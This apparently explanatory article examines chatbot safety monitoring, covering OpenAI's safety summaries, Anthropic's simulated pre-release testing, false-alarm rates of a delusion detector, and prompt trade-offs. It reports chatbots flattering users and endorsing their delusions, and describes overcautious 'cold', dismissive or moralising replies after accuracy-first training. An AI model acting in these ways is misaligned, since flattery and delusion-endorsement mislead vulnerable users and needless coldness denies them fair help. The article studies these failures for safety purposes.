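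An October 2025 update changed the replies themselves, and OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer that fell short of its standards in conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, OpenAI's score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the company expected 95% reliability in longer conversations. If that means 95% of individual replies meet the standards, and failures are independent, only 36% of 20-turn conversations would have no failures.

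OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes something closer to whole-conversation monitoring. A specially trained model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. In long single conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many failures remain. The system covers only those two risks. OpenAI names biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions but doesn't mention delusions or sycophancy.

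Anthropic relies heavily on simulated conversations to test models before release. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator model probes each new model in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen traits. This testing can still miss rare problems. A failure that appeared in none of the 4,100 sessions could have a true rate as high as about 0.07% in such sessions, which is close to the share of real Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

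### False alarms and privacy

Monitoring real conversations for delusions would produce many false alarms. In the checks on the donated logs, 75% of the chatbot messages that Mehta and colleagues' labelling program flagged did endorse a delusion, and the program caught 82% of all the messages that endorsed one. Its overall flag rate implies that it also flagged roughly one in ten of the messages that didn't. If one message in 1,000 endorsed a delusion and the error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of the flags would be false. The program would probably do better on ordinary conversations, where few messages resemble a delusion, but most flags could still be wrong.

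A running score helps because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose each flagged reply adds 1 to the score and the monitor again keeps 90% of the score each turn. With these error rates, a harmless conversation would average about 1.0, and a conversation in which half of the replies endorse a delusion would average about 4.6. An alarm set at 3.5 would rarely go off in the harmless conversation and usually go off in the delusional one. But errors that repeat do not cancel out. If the program mistakes a user's religion or novel for a delusion, every reply about it raises the score.

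A false alarm does a healthy user little harm if the system only starts a fresh context or retrieves contrary evidence, but it could do real damage if the system locks her account or contacts someone on her behalf. A monitor could therefore use a low threshold for mild responses and a much higher one for drastic ones.

To monitor whole conversations, a company must also analyse, and perhaps store, some of the most private things people write. Stanford HAI reports that Moore and colleagues recommend filters that flag harmful conversations but accept that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes that could carry over into a user's next conversation. A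 running score would reveal less than a written summary if it leaked, but it would be harder for the user to challenge.

### When a chatbot becomes too resistant

Telling models to put accuracy first had a side effect in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, who also checked whether models ignored or misrepresented feelings the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices. The table shows the results for two models, including a third prompt that asks for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

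| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 5.5% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7% | 42% | 3% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 25% | 0.9% | 8% | 0.9% or less |

All eight models became colder with the accuracy prompt, five by more than chance would explain. About half of the cold failures were serious, while nearly all of the remaining sycophancy was mild. The balanced prompt prevented most of this coldness, but Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted it by hand to score well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also tried simpler wording on four models. A three-sentence accuracy prompt made three of them colder, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder.

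Released models show a milder version of the same trade-off. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more and thinks this explains the model's higher recovery rate, but the pushback sometimes felt excessive in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in the previous Sonnet model, but slightly more frequent "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much.

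A chatbot can also become too stubborn. Suppose it is right at the start of 90% of its disputes with users. If it never yields, it is still right in 90% at the end. If it abandons 5% of its right answers under pressure but accepts good reasons to give up 80% of its wrong ones, it ends up right in 93.5%. If it starts out right in only 60% of disputes, it ends up right in 60% by never yielding and 89% by yielding at those same rates. Stubbornness is therefore most harmful when the chatbot knows least about the subject, such as a quarrel it has heard about only from the user.

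Training a chatbot to hold its position could also make delusional spirals worse. If the chatbot has already endorsed a false belief, it may keep defending that belief when the user begins to doubt it. SYCON Bench's debate test would not reveal this, because it rewards a model for keeping an assigned position whether or not it is true.

In FIGS, the accuracy prompt made models colder, but all eight still changed their positions when the user supplied good evidence, as they did with the ordinary prompt. The evidence in such scenarios can be very clear, though, as in Pulipaka and colleagues' example of a verified message in which a colleague admits to sabotage. Real users more often have partial evidence, or a change of heart that they can't fully explain. Myakala and colleagues found that models that keep closely to the facts can miss genuine changes of mind.
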